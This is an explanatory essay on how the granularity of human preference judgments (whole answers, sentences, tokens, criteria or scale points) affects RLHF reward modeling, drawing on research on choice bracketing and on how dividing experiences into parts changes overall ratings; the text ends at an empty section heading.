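# At What Granularity Should Human Preferences About AI Outputs Be Elicited and Modeled?

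## What does it mean to ask for a preference at a given granularity?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn part of their behavior from human judgments. People say which of two answers is better, or how good one answer is, and developers train the model to produce more of what people preferred. The granularity of a judgment is the size of the piece of output it covers. An annotator, a person whom a developer pays to judge outputs, can compare two complete answers, grade one answer sentence by sentence, mark a bad passage or, in principle, score single words.

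Granularity matters because people often decide differently when they face the same choices together rather than one at a time. Decision researchers call it narrow bracketing when a person makes each of several connected choices in isolation, and broad bracketing when she considers their combined result. If annotators do something similar with text, asking them about sentences may train a model toward different things than asking them about whole answers.

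Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a certain painkiller is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. The model replies in four sentences (the wording is fictional and no medical advice):

1. Yes, you can take this painkiller with your blood pressure tablets.
2. That holds only for a day or two at the lowest dose, and only if your kidneys are healthy.
3. If you take it for longer, it can raise your blood pressure and harm your kidneys.
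4. Do not use it for more than a couple of days, because it can push up your blood pressure and damage your kidneys.

The answer as a whole is sound, if a little repetitive. Its sentences look different when judged one at a time. The first is a reassurance that some patients should not act on, and it is true only when read with the second. The fourth would be a valuable warning if the answer had no other, but it repeats the third.

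### How judgments become training

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. After each token, it computes probabilities for what could come next and draws the next token from them. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) treats each draw as an action, like a move in a board game. Even the short painkiller answer contains dozens of these actions.

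The usual way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first collect judgments from annotators. They then build a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score, and fit it so that its scores predict those judgments. Finally, they train the language model by trial and error. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model does the scoring because annotators could not read everything the language model writes during training.

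OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example for language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine complete answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. (The paper's three steps start with training on answers the contractors wrote themselves, and they treat collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model as one step.) The contractors agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so a reward model has to learn from rankings that conflict, and it needs a rule that connects scores to probabilities.

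That rule is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A, the painkiller answer without its fourth sentence, has a score of 2.0, and B, the full answer, has a score of 1.0. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that about 73 of 100 annotators will choose the shorter version. It would predict 50 if the scores were equal and about 95 if the gap were 3. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result.

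Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the shorter version and 1.31 if she picked the longer one. The same formula applies whether A and B are complete answers, single sentences or clips of a robot walking.

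### The unit judged, the unit scored and the unit credited

A developer who builds this pipeline has to choose three units. The elicitation unit is the piece of output that a person judges. The modeling unit is the piece that the reward model scores. The credit assignment unit is the piece to which the training algorithm attributes gains or losses in reward. Researchers use "granularity" for all three, which can differ within one system.

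A reward model can score smaller units of text than the ones people judge. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Yang and colleagues that adds up a reward for every token in a response and fits the total to comparisons of responses with the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper's own method scores sentences and also learns those scores from labels on complete responses. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) learns scores for short segments of text from the same kind of labels.

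In the painkiller answer, if the sentence scores must add up to 2.0 for the shorter version and 1.0 for the full one, and the first three sentences score the same in both, then the fourth must score −1.0, even though no annotator called it bad. The comparison also doesn't determine the individual scores of the first three sentences, which could be −1, 2 and 1 or 0.5, 0.5 and 1, since both sets add up to 2.0. Choosing between these sets requires comparisons with other answers or assumptions that the designers build into the model.

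The reverse arrangement combines labels on small pieces into one score for the whole. Process reward models, which score each step of a longer output, often work this way in mathematics. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the strictest rule, which scores each step 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so a single wrong step gives the whole solution a zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies probabilities instead, so a ten-step solution in which every step is 95 percent likely to be right scores about 0.60. *PRISM* (2026), which uses step labels from a model rather than a person, computes a ratio from the counts of good, neutral and bad steps but gives the final answer more weight. A solution scores below 0.3 if its final answer is wrong, however good its steps look, and at least 0.5 if the answer is right.

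So the same labels can produce very different totals. Ten steps with one error and a correct final answer score zero under the textbook's rule and 0.5 or more in *PRISM*. Multiplication makes sense for a proof, where one false step invalidates the whole argument, but much less sense for the painkiller answer. A checker who sees each sentence only with those before it could well mark the first sentence wrong, which would make the product zero even though the second sentence corrects it. It is also unclear what counts as a step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that merge neighboring steps, one that uses the model's confidence to decide where to divide the text, and one that works at the level of tokens.

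Credit assignment can be finer than either of the other units. InstructGPT's reward model gave one score at the end of an answer, yet training had to change the probabilities of all the tokens in it. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) calls this a "granularity mismatch" and studies it in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks through a series of actions such as searches or file edits. Some widely used methods give the same credit to every token the agent writes during a task. Even then, under one common way of averaging, two actions with identical credit affect training by different amounts if one took more tokens to write.

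*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the reward more deliberately, first among sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence, with the token shares adding up to the sentence's reward. The algorithm learns the shares during reinforcement learning while the reward model stays fixed. It uses no further human judgments, so the finer rewards add no information about what annotators value. Some token-level signals do not come from annotators at all. When training InstructGPT, for example, Ouyang and colleagues penalized the model at each token for drifting from its earlier version, to stop it from over-optimizing the reward.

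Technical terms don't reliably show which unit a researcher means. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, sort preferences into those about actions, states and whole trajectories. But an "action" is a complete response in InstructGPT's setup and a single token in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes*. The latter paper also uses "sentence level" to describe a reward model fitted to complete responses.

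### Criteria and scale points

Granularity can also refer to the number of criteria or the number of points on the rating scale, and neither requires dividing the text. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge scores one by one and then combines, usually as a weighted sum. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that a longer checklist divides the standard of judgment and can leave the text whole. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies the stretch of behavior being judged, the choice between judging an instance and judging its features, and the number of possible answers as separate dimensions.

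InstructGPT's evaluation form shows how independent they are. Labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions, among them whether the answer made things up and whether it gave harmful advice. That is twelve criteria on two different scales, and the elicitation unit was the complete answer throughout. For the painkiller answer the options look like this:

| What the developer makes finer | Question to the annotator |
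|---|---|
| Nothing | Is this answer good or bad? |
| The text | Is sentence 1 good or bad? Sentence 2? Sentence 3? Sentence 4? |
| The criteria | Is this answer accurate? Is it complete? Is it concise? |
| The scale | How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? |

Finer scales also have benefits. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, 2025) call any scale with more than two points "granular" and report that well-known training projects have used scales of 3 to 19 points. They asked 39 crowdworkers 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale and tested how many people's answers it takes to predict the spread of opinion in the rest of the group. They kept the questions the same and changed only the scale. With two-point answers, a learned method of combining them did little better than a simple average. With five points it needed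 about 44 percent fewer people than the average did, and with eleven points about 54 percent fewer.

Developers do not always use the full scale they give annotators. Annotators for Meta's Llama 3 could rate one response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers then merged the top two levels and discarded the comparisons rated at the other two.

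### Which units developers have used

The gap between what people judge and what the model scores has existed since the start of modern RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. The reward function scored every time step, and a clip's score was the sum of its steps' scores.

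Christiano and colleagues chose the length of the clips largely for efficiency. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, and with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was happening. They settled on roughly the shortest clip for which judging time grew in proportion to length. In a test on the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons to reach the same result. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers in that test, so the test measured how much information a comparison carries, not whether people judge frames and clips by the same standard.

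*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a general trade-off in which large units give people context but leave the credit assignment problem to the algorithm, while small units are easier to learn from but tedious to label.

By 2022, with InstructGPT, people were judging language model outputs as complete responses, and they mostly still do. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment from the Perspective of Reward Design* (2025) finds that most preference datasets consist of comparisons between full responses and that human-labeled token data is scarce. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists three sources of finer rewards: people who label steps or tokens, a strong language model that edits or criticizes the response, and inference from labels on the whole response. Only the first involves asking people to judge smaller parts of a response.

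Credit assignment now covers a much wider range of units. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) sorts current methods by whether they assign credit to tokens, segments, turns, or individual agents in a team. *How Much, Then Where* reports that the supervision used to train an agent is still almost always a single outcome at the end of the task. Developers have also added criteria. Shan and Shao find rubric-like standards in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include consistency over a long dialogue, which no annotator could judge from one response.

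## How do people choose when decisions are bundled or separated?

Psychologists and economists have long studied whether the size of a question changes people's answers, using experiments with money, snacks and concert tickets rather than text. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) gave the subject its name. People bracket broadly when they weigh connected choices together, and narrowly when they settle each one alone.

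*Choice Bracketing revisited* (Wong and Feldman, 2025) repeats a smoking example from the 1999 paper. A smoker who considers one cigarette today weighs a small pleasure against a tiny harm. If she considers 365 cigarettes this year, the harm may look much larger than the pleasure, even though each cigarette is the same.

Several factors affect whether people bracket choices broadly or narrowly. One is limited mental capacity, since ten yes-or-no choices have 1,024 possible combinations, too many for anyone to weigh. Another is inertia. People tend to take a problem in the form in which it reaches them, so they answer two questions on separate pages separately. People also group choices by habit, such as by weekly budget or by weekend. And they sometimes set a narrow bracket on purpose, as a dieter does with a daily limit.

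Wong and Feldman tested seven of the studies that Read and colleagues had reviewed, using 896 Americans recruited online, and found support for six. In one study, participants imagined being a poor student who has already spent $50 on entertainment and wants a $30 concert ticket. Some had a budget of $50 a week and were on the last day of the week, while others had $200 a month and were on the seventh day of the month. People with the monthly budget were more likely to buy the ticket. In another study, participants ordered free but fattening puddings for a week away from home. They ordered fewer when they planned the whole week on one page than when they planned weekdays and weekend separately.

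The study that failed offered participants a bet on each of five days, with a 50 percent chance of winning $40 and a 50 percent chance of losing $25. Deciding about all five days at once did not make them more willing to take the first bet. Wong and Feldman also tested a yearly entertainment budget and a separate pudding order for each day, and found no detectable effect from either. They argue that researchers define bracketing too loosely and don't distinguish it clearly from related ideas such as framing and mental accounting (the habit of sorting money into separate pots).

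### The 1981 gambles

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1981. They asked 150 people to imagine facing two decisions at the same time and to examine both before answering.

| Decision | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: a sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second | C: a sure loss of $750 | 13% |
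| Second | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

Each majority choice is reasonable on its own. B is worth $250 on average, so people who pick A give up $10 of expected value for certainty. C and D both cost $750 on average, but D offers a chance of losing nothing.

Combining the two choices reveals the problem. Choosing A and D gives a sure gain of $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000, while choosing B and C gives a sure loss of $750 and a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000.

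| Combination | With 25% probability | With 75% probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gains $240 | loses $760 |
| B and C | gains $250 | loses $750 |

The two combinations have the same odds, but B with C is $10 better than A with D in both the good case and the bad one. Yet 73 percent of the respondents chose A with D, and the shares in the first table imply that only 2 or 3 percent chose B with C. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combinations as a single choice, with the outcomes already added up, everyone chose B with C.

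This example is useful because we can identify the mistake without knowing the person's tastes. A cautious person and a gambler should both prefer $250 to $240 and a loss of $750 to a loss of $760. Economists say that one option dominates another when it is better in this way.

The design can show that people fail to bracket broadly, but not that they bracket narrowly. Ellis and Freeman (2024) point out in *Revealing choice bracketing* that researchers had often assumed narrow bracketing without testing it. The 27 percent who didn't choose A and D together could have been bracketing broadly or narrowly.

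In 2009, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker tested the gambles again, using real and hypothetical payments in the laboratory and hypothetical payments outside it. Ellis and Freeman report that with real money, 28 percent chose A and D and 11 percent chose B and C. The dominated choice, A and D, was more common with hypothetical payments, reaching 66 percent in one version.

The fall from 73 percent to 28 is weak evidence of more careful thinking, because 61 percent of the paid participants chose one of the other two combinations, which fit either kind of bracketing. To estimate how many people bracket each way, Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model to the survey answers, assuming that everyone had the same attitude to risk and bracketed either fully narrowly or fully broadly. In the best fit, 89 percent of people bracketed narrowly and 11 percent broadly. They also proved that almost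 any narrow bracketer will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple gambles. The only exceptions are people whose attitude to risk doesn't change with their wealth.

Other studies have found similar behavior. Ellis and Freeman describe an experiment by Gneezy and Potters in which people invested less in a risky asset when they decided and saw the returns one period at a time than when they committed for three periods in advance. Fallucchi and Kaufmann found narrow bracketing in choices about paid work. The investors in the first experiment differed in how many periods each decision covered, but an observer who saw only the period-by-period investors would think them more timid than the others.

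### How Ellis and Freeman separated bracketing from taste

Ellis and Freeman wanted a test that could prove either kind of bracketing wrong without assuming that everyone has the same preferences. They ran three experiments with about 100 people each, recruited from student pools at two Canadian laboratories. Every participant made five decisions on paper. Some decisions had two parts, printed on separate pages and stapled under a cover sheet that gave the number of parts. The experimenters picked one decision at random and based payment on the total across its parts. Before starting, participants had to calculate the payment from a two-part decision in a quiz, so they knew this rule.

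In the Risk experiment, people divided tokens between an asset that paid out if a die landed on 1 to 3 and one that paid out if it landed on 4 to 6. In the Social experiment, they divided tokens between two anonymous strangers. In the Shopping experiment, they bought imaginary apples and oranges, and a table listed what each final basket would earn.

One of the Risk decisions had two parts. In the first, people split 10 tokens between a low roll, which paid $1 per token, and a high roll, which paid $1.20. In the second, they split 16 tokens between the same rolls, at $1 per token for either. The most common answer put 4 tokens on low and 6 on high in the first part, and 8 on each in the second. Each part looks sensibly hedged, but together they pay $12 on a low roll and $15.20 on a high one.

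A broad bracketer would put all 10 tokens of the first part on the high roll, where each earns the extra 20 cents, and use the second part to balance the total, even though each part looks lopsided on its own. If she puts 12 of the second part's tokens on low and 4 on high, she gets $12 on a low roll, the same as the common answer, and $16 on a high roll, 80 cents more. If she puts 14 on low and 2 on high, she gets $14 on either roll.

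To test for narrow bracketing, the experiment included the same 10-token part in three decisions, once alone and twice alongside another part. A narrow bracketer ignores the other part, so she should divide the 10 tokens the same way all three times, whether she is cautious or reckless. A broad bracketer should adjust her division to the other part. Her totals should be consistent from one decision to the next, and she should never give up money she could have had, as the common answer above does.

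In symbols, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be what a person chooses in the two parts and let $u$ be a function that measures how much she values a bundle. A narrow bracketer picks $x_1$ to maximize $u(x_1)$ and then, separately, $x_2$ to maximize $u(x_2)$. A broad bracketer picks both to maximize $u(x_1 + x_2)$. Ellis and Freeman also tested people against a mixture of the two:

$$\alpha\,[u(x_1) + u(x_2)] + (1 - \alpha)\,u(x_1 + x_2)$$

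An $\alpha$ of 1 means fully narrow bracketing, and an $\alpha$ of 0 means fully broad bracketing. Values in between describe someone who thinks about the other part, but not enough.

Across the three experiments, Ellis and Freeman found that 40 to 43 percent of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 percent with broad bracketing, allowing for small slips such as one or two misplaced tokens. Many people fitted neither pattern, so Ellis and Freeman also worked out which pattern described each person best, giving less credit to patterns that fit more of the possible sets of answers. In the Risk and Social experiments, for example, only 6 of about 63 million possible sets fit strict narrow bracketing, while 35,797 fit a mixture of narrow and broad bracketing. After this adjustment, narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of participants, broad bracketing 13 percent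 and intermediate cases 6 percent.

The narrow rule best fits the answers of 74 percent of people, but this does not mean that they all follow it exactly. Still, random answers would almost never come as close to the rule as many of these did.

People also seem to fall into two groups. Ellis and Freeman knew $u$ from the payment formula in the Shopping experiment, so they could estimate $\alpha$ for each person. The best estimate lay in the range that includes fully narrow bracketing for 64 percent of people, and in the range that includes fully broad bracketing for 24 percent. Nobody's best estimate fell between 0.25 and 0.71. Averaging over the whole group would have made the typical shopper appear to half-consider the other part, which hardly anyone did.

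The cost of narrow bracketing was modest. The Shopping formula was

$$\text{pay} = \tfrac{2}{5}\left(\sqrt{\text{apples}} + \sqrt{\text{oranges}}\right)^2$$

so a balanced basket earned more than a lopsided one. In one decision, the first shop sold apples for 2 tokens and oranges for 1, and the shopper had 8 tokens to spend there. The second shop sold both for 2, and she had 24 tokens. A perfect narrow bracketer buys 1 apple and 6 oranges, then 6 of each, and earns about $14.93. A broad bracketer buys 8 oranges where they are cheap and then 10 apples and 2 oranges, which makes 10 of each and earns $16. Freeman told Simon Fraser University (2024) that narrow bracketing cost people roughly 5 to 10 percent in the experiment.

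Difficulty with the payment table can't explain the losses. In a one-part decision, shoppers earned on average only 5 cents less than the maximum. In the two-part decisions they fell short by $1.05 and $1.24.

### Fairness in parts and in total

The Social experiment is the closest of the three to annotation, because participants decided for other people and their own pay did not depend on the split. It used the same numbers as the Risk experiment, with two strangers in place of the two die results. Narrow bracketing best described 75 percent of the participants, and broad bracketing best described 10 percent.

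The broad bracketers all gave each stranger $14 in total. In the part with 16 one-dollar tokens, they gave one stranger $14 and the other $2, and in the other part they gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12. Anyone who saw only the $14 and $2 split would conclude that they cared little about equality. The narrow bracketers split the $16 almost evenly, at $7.75 and $8.25 on average, but left the strangers with unequal totals across the two parts.

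Narrow and broad bracketers seem to have had similar values. In a one-part decision, narrow bracketers left an average difference of $2.17 between the strangers' payments and broad bracketers left $2.56, and the gap between these averages could easily be chance. Ellis and Freeman conclude that researchers should infer a narrow bracketer's preferences from the parts of a decision and a broad bracketer's from the whole. Using the wrong unit can make a person who cares about fairness look indifferent to it.

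### Does it help to show people the whole?

If people bracket narrowly because they overlook the other part, pointing it out should help. Ellis and Freeman tested this online with 200 new participants in the Risk experiment. Half got an instruction, repeated at the top of the screen, to examine both parts first. Some saw the two parts side by side, and others clicked between tabs.

Neither change had much effect. Only 2 of the 200 people met the standard for broad bracketing, while narrow bracketing best described 84.5 percent. Of the 102 people with tabs, 28 opened both tabs before making their final choices in both two-part decisions, and 21 of those 28 still bracketed narrowly. The instruction made people look at both parts more often but didn't make them combine the two. Ellis and Freeman warn against drawing strong conclusions from these results, because broad bracketing was so rare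 in every version, and they suspect that stronger help would work better. Tversky and Kahneman gave stronger help in 1981 when they showed people gambles that were already combined.

The type of task may matter more than the layout. Broad bracketing best described 27 percent of people in the Shopping experiment, compared with 10 percent in Social and 2 percent in Risk. In a 2020 draft of the paper, Ellis and Freeman suggested that people may reason more broadly when a task feels like solving a problem than when it feels like choosing what they like. Shopping had a correct answer that anyone could look up in the payment table, while answers in the other two could depend on taste. In the later version, Ellis and Freeman add other possible explanations, including the more natural setting and the special difficulty of thinking about risk, and say they can't distinguish between the explanations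 with their data. When they repeated the Shopping experiment online, only 5 of 46 people bracketed broadly, so having a correct answer is not enough to make people bracket broadly.

### When the narrow choice is the better one

Read and colleagues think people are generally better off bundling their decisions (broad bracketing), because it lets them take all the consequences into account. But they also argue that narrower bracketing sometimes produces better decisions.

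One reason is effort. Taken literally, broad bracketing would require a person to consider every choice she will ever face, and a loss of 5 to 10 percent may be a fair price for avoiding that. Often there is no loss at all. Vorjohann (2020), in *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, models narrow bracketing as a failure to notice how the parts of a decision interact. If the parts are independent of each other, nothing is lost by ignoring the connection. (When such independence allows judgments of parts to be added up is a question of additivity, which needs its own treatment.)

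Self-control is another reason to bracket narrowly. A writer who owes her publisher a book in a year can tell herself that one idle day makes no difference. A daily target of two pages removes that excuse. Koch and Nafziger (2016) study how people set such goals, and the brackets in which they evaluate them, to control their own behavior. Narrow bracketing gives up useful flexibility in this case, but the person may be better off without it.

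Variety is the most troublesome case for advocates of bundling. Daniel Read and George Loewenstein (1995) found that people pick more varied items when they choose several at once than when they choose them one by one. In one of their experiments, trick-or-treating children chose between two kinds of chocolate bar, and each child put both of their bars in the same bag. Every child who chose two bars at a single house took one of each kind, but only 48 percent of those who chose one bar at each of two neighboring houses ended up with two different bars.

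Here neither choice dominates the other. A child who likes one bar much better has good reason to take two of it, and a child who enjoys a change has good reason to mix. Read and Loewenstein tested and rejected several explanations that would make the extra variety sensible. They attributed most of the effect to bracketing itself and to what they called time contraction. In bracketing, people treat items they choose together as a set, and they seem to want variety in a set. In time contraction, people imagine long intervals as if they were short. Someone who picks snacks for the next three weeks pictures eating them almost in a row, so she chooses variety to avoid boredom that the week between snacks would have prevented. Separate choices would serve her better, because in week two she is left with her second-favorite snack.

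Sometimes, though, a bundled question reveals a preference that separate questions don't. In another study that Wong and Feldman replicated, people planned two Saturdays. They had to read a novel on one and a driver's manual on the other, and plant flowers on one and pull weeds on the other. People who scheduled everything together were more likely to give each Saturday one pleasant task and one tedious one. Those who scheduled the reading and the gardening separately had no obvious opportunity to express a wish for balance.

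The Saturdays and the snacks differ in whether people care about the mix once they live with it. A bundled question leads people to think about balance and variety, whether or not these matter to them. The pudding study has the same ambiguity. A person might order fewer puddings because she has finally considered her health or because she thinks seven desserts look greedy on a form, and the number ordered doesn't show which.

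### What carries over to annotators

Unlike most of these participants, annotators don't live with the consequences of their answers. A narrow bracketer in the Shopping experiment lost her own money, but if an annotator misjudges a sentence about painkillers, the person who might be harmed is a user she will never meet. The Social experiment suggests that people still bracket narrowly when the consequences fall on others, since participants did so with strangers' money. But their decisions involved real money, so the result may not apply to rating text.

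Text also has no agreed formula for combining the values of its parts into a total. Tversky and Kahneman could prove that choosing A with D was a mistake because the dollars from two gambles add up. If an annotator approves of every sentence in the painkiller answer but dislikes the whole, no such calculation can determine which judgment to discard.

An annotator who rates each sentence by itself may not have made a mistake. The answer's last two sentences give the same warning, so they are substitutes, and the second adds little once the reader has seen the first. She may still give both high marks, which is defensible if the question is "Is this sentence useful?" The error arises when a developer adds the two marks together and rewards the model for repeating itself. In the economists' experiments, the person who bracketed narrowly also made the final decision, whereas in annotation one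 person can judge the parts and another can combine them.

The findings about layout are more directly useful because they suggest that annotators who see the complete answer but judge one sentence at a time may still ignore the rest. The 1981 respondents could see both gambles and were told to examine both, yet most still chose the dominated pair. Ellis and Freeman's reminder did little better. A developer who uses this layout would therefore have to check whether annotators take the context into account. They may do so somewhat more with text, because a reader can hardly understand "That holds only for a day or two" without the sentence before it, whereas each gamble made complete sense alone.

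Differences between annotators could also disappear in pooled data. Suppose most annotators judge each sentence in isolation and a few judge it by what it adds to the answer. A reward model that learns one score from all their labels will give a score between the two groups' ratings, just as the average shopper in Ellis and Freeman's data half-considered the other shop. To tell the annotators apart, a developer could borrow the test for narrow bracketing and show each person the same sentence in several answers. If an annotator rates the second warning the same when the first is missing, she is judging the sentence alone.

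## How does dividing something into parts change the verdict on the whole?

Most of the bracketing experiments gave people several choices to make. In other experiments, psychologists gave people just one thing to judge, such as a noise, a set of plates or a job applicant, and varied whether they presented it in one piece, in several pieces or next to an alternative. None of these experiments used AI outputs, so what they imply about annotators is still an untested prediction.

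### Sounds with and without gaps

Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, played 54 students at Duke University annoying sounds that resembled an emergency broadcast signal and changed in loudness. One pattern got steadily louder, one got steadily softer, one got softer and then louder, and one got louder and then softer. All four had the same total intensity, so a listener who simply averaged the annoyance would have rated them alike.

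Each student heard every pattern twice, once without a break and once with five-second silences between the parts. After each sound, the student rated how annoying the whole sound had been, from 0 to 100.

| How the sound ended | Average rating, continuous | Average rating, with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Getting louder | 81.5 | 74.3 |
| Getting softer | 51.3 | 58.8 |

The ending changed annoyance ratings by about 30 points when the sound was continuous and by about 15 when it had gaps. The average rating was about 66 in both cases, so the gaps reduced the effect of the ending without making the sounds more or less annoying overall.

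The silences also gave the students a rest, which could have affected the ratings, but a second experiment, with 120 students, avoided this problem. They watched a bar chart of stocks that a computer had supposedly chosen to suit their taste in investments, then rated their satisfaction with their performance as investors. The bars moved smoothly for some students and in five distinct steps for others, over the same length of time. Students preferred portfolios that ended by rising, but the preference was weaker when the bars moved in steps.

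Ariely and Zauberman explain these results by assuming that once part of an experience ends, people remember their verdict on it but not its pattern, and that they rely mostly on the average when they combine several verdicts. The pattern therefore matters within a part but much less across parts.

Suppose someone's enjoyment of a play rises through the scores 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Suppose also that her verdict on any unbroken part lies halfway between its average and its ending:

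$$\text{verdict} = \frac{\text{average} + \text{ending}}{2}$$

If she experiences the play as one piece, the average is 6.5 and the ending is 9, so her verdict is 7.75. If the same scores come in reverse order, the ending is 4 and her verdict is 5.25. If she instead experiences the improving play as three separate acts, with scores of 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9, her verdicts on the acts are 4.75, 6.75 and 8.75, which average 6.75.

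| How she experiences the play | Improving play | Declining play | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 7.75 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| Three acts | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Six separate moments | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

Under this rule, division can even change which of two plays she prefers. A play that scores 7 throughout gets a verdict of 7 however it is divided. The improving play gets 7.75 undivided, so she prefers it, but dividing it into three acts lowers its verdict to 6.75, and she then prefers the other.

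The formula is only an illustration, and the experiment supports the direction of its prediction more than the size. Full separation should have removed the effect of the pattern, but the gaps only halved it. Ariely and Zauberman reply that sounds played close together in time and rated together still seem to belong together. They chose a mild form of division to keep the two versions comparable.

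If the same holds for AI outputs, an answer that starts badly and ends well should get a lower overall rating when annotators see it in separate boxes than when they see it as continuous text. An answer that starts well and gets worse should get a higher one. The effect may be weaker for text because annotators can reread earlier sentences, whereas the students could not replay a sound.

### Rating each moment changes the final rating

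In both experiments, some of the students, chosen at random, also rated the experience continuously by moving a marker on the screen while the sound played or the stock prices changed. They then gave a final rating like everyone else.

| How the sound ended | Final rating only | Moment-by-moment ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Getting louder | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| Getting softer | 52.0 | 57.7 |

Having people keep reporting their annoyance reduced the effect of the ending from about 28 points to about 19, even though both groups heard the same sounds. Ariely and Zauberman suspect that people who do this divide the experience for themselves into a mild part, a medium part and a bad part.

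The evidence is weaker for each row of this table than for the effect as a whole. The two rows have p-values (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance alone) of 0.046 and 0.024, but these appear to count only differences in the expected direction. Counting both directions would give about 0.09 and 0.05. The test across all four patterns gave a p-value below 0.002, and the same test in the stock experiment gave one below 0.001.

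Experiments with pain gave similar results. In *Combining Experiences Over Time* (Ariely, 1998), people rated painful heat or pressure after it stopped. Their ratings depended mainly on how intense the pain was at the end and whether it rose or fell in the second half. These influences were weaker when people also reported their pain continuously. In one experiment, people also rated the whole session after 42 painful stimuli in about an hour. That rating followed the average pain rather than the pattern, as the two assumptions would predict, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

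*Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003) reports four further experiments in which dividing an experience reduced the effect of its trend and made people weight its parts more equally. But all these studies come from the same small team, and independent replications are hard to find, so the effects of division and of moment-by-moment rating are plausible but not well established.

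If the second effect is real, annotators who grade every sentence before the whole answer will give overall grades closer to the average of their sentence grades. A developer who tests whether sentence grades can stand in for overall grades by collecting both from the same people may therefore cause some of the agreement by asking for the sentence grades first. The developer could estimate how much by having a second group grade only the whole answer.

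### Peaks and endings

According to an older and better-known theory, the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. Kahneman and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, describe a study in which people watched short, plotless films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had a short version and one three times as long. A weighted average of a viewer's peak and final ratings predicted her overall verdict well, and the film's length had no separate effect.

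Later research supports the rule. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from earlier research and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-and-end scores and overall verdicts, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The beginning, the least intense moment and the trend all had weaker effects, and duration had almost none. But the average of all the moments predicted verdicts about as well as the peak and end did.

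If the peak and end correlate highly with overall ratings, that doesn't prove that people ignore everything else. The peak and end are part of the average, and an experience that is pleasant throughout will have a high peak, end and average. To tell which of these people use, researchers need experiences that differ on one measure but not another. Ariely and Zauberman's sounds had equal averages but different endings.

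Small pleasures seem to be an exception to the peak-end rule. A 2008 experiment found that trick-or-treating children were less satisfied with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the chocolate bar alone. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tested the idea again in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, people rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.72 for a Mars bar, 4.53 for a lollipop, and 5.76 for a Mars bar followed by a lollipop. A statistical comparison favored "no peak-end effect" over a peak-end effect by 12 to 1. Ending with the less satisfying candy didn't lower people's ratings, but the extra candy didn't noticeably raise them either.

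The peak-end rule predicts that overall ratings of AI outputs will depend heavily on the best or worst passage and on the last few lines, and hardly at all on length. The candy results and the strong performance of the plain average make this prediction tentative. Testing it would require answers whose passages have the same average quality but a different order. That is harder to arrange with text than with noise, because moving a sentence can change its meaning.

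### Judging one option or two

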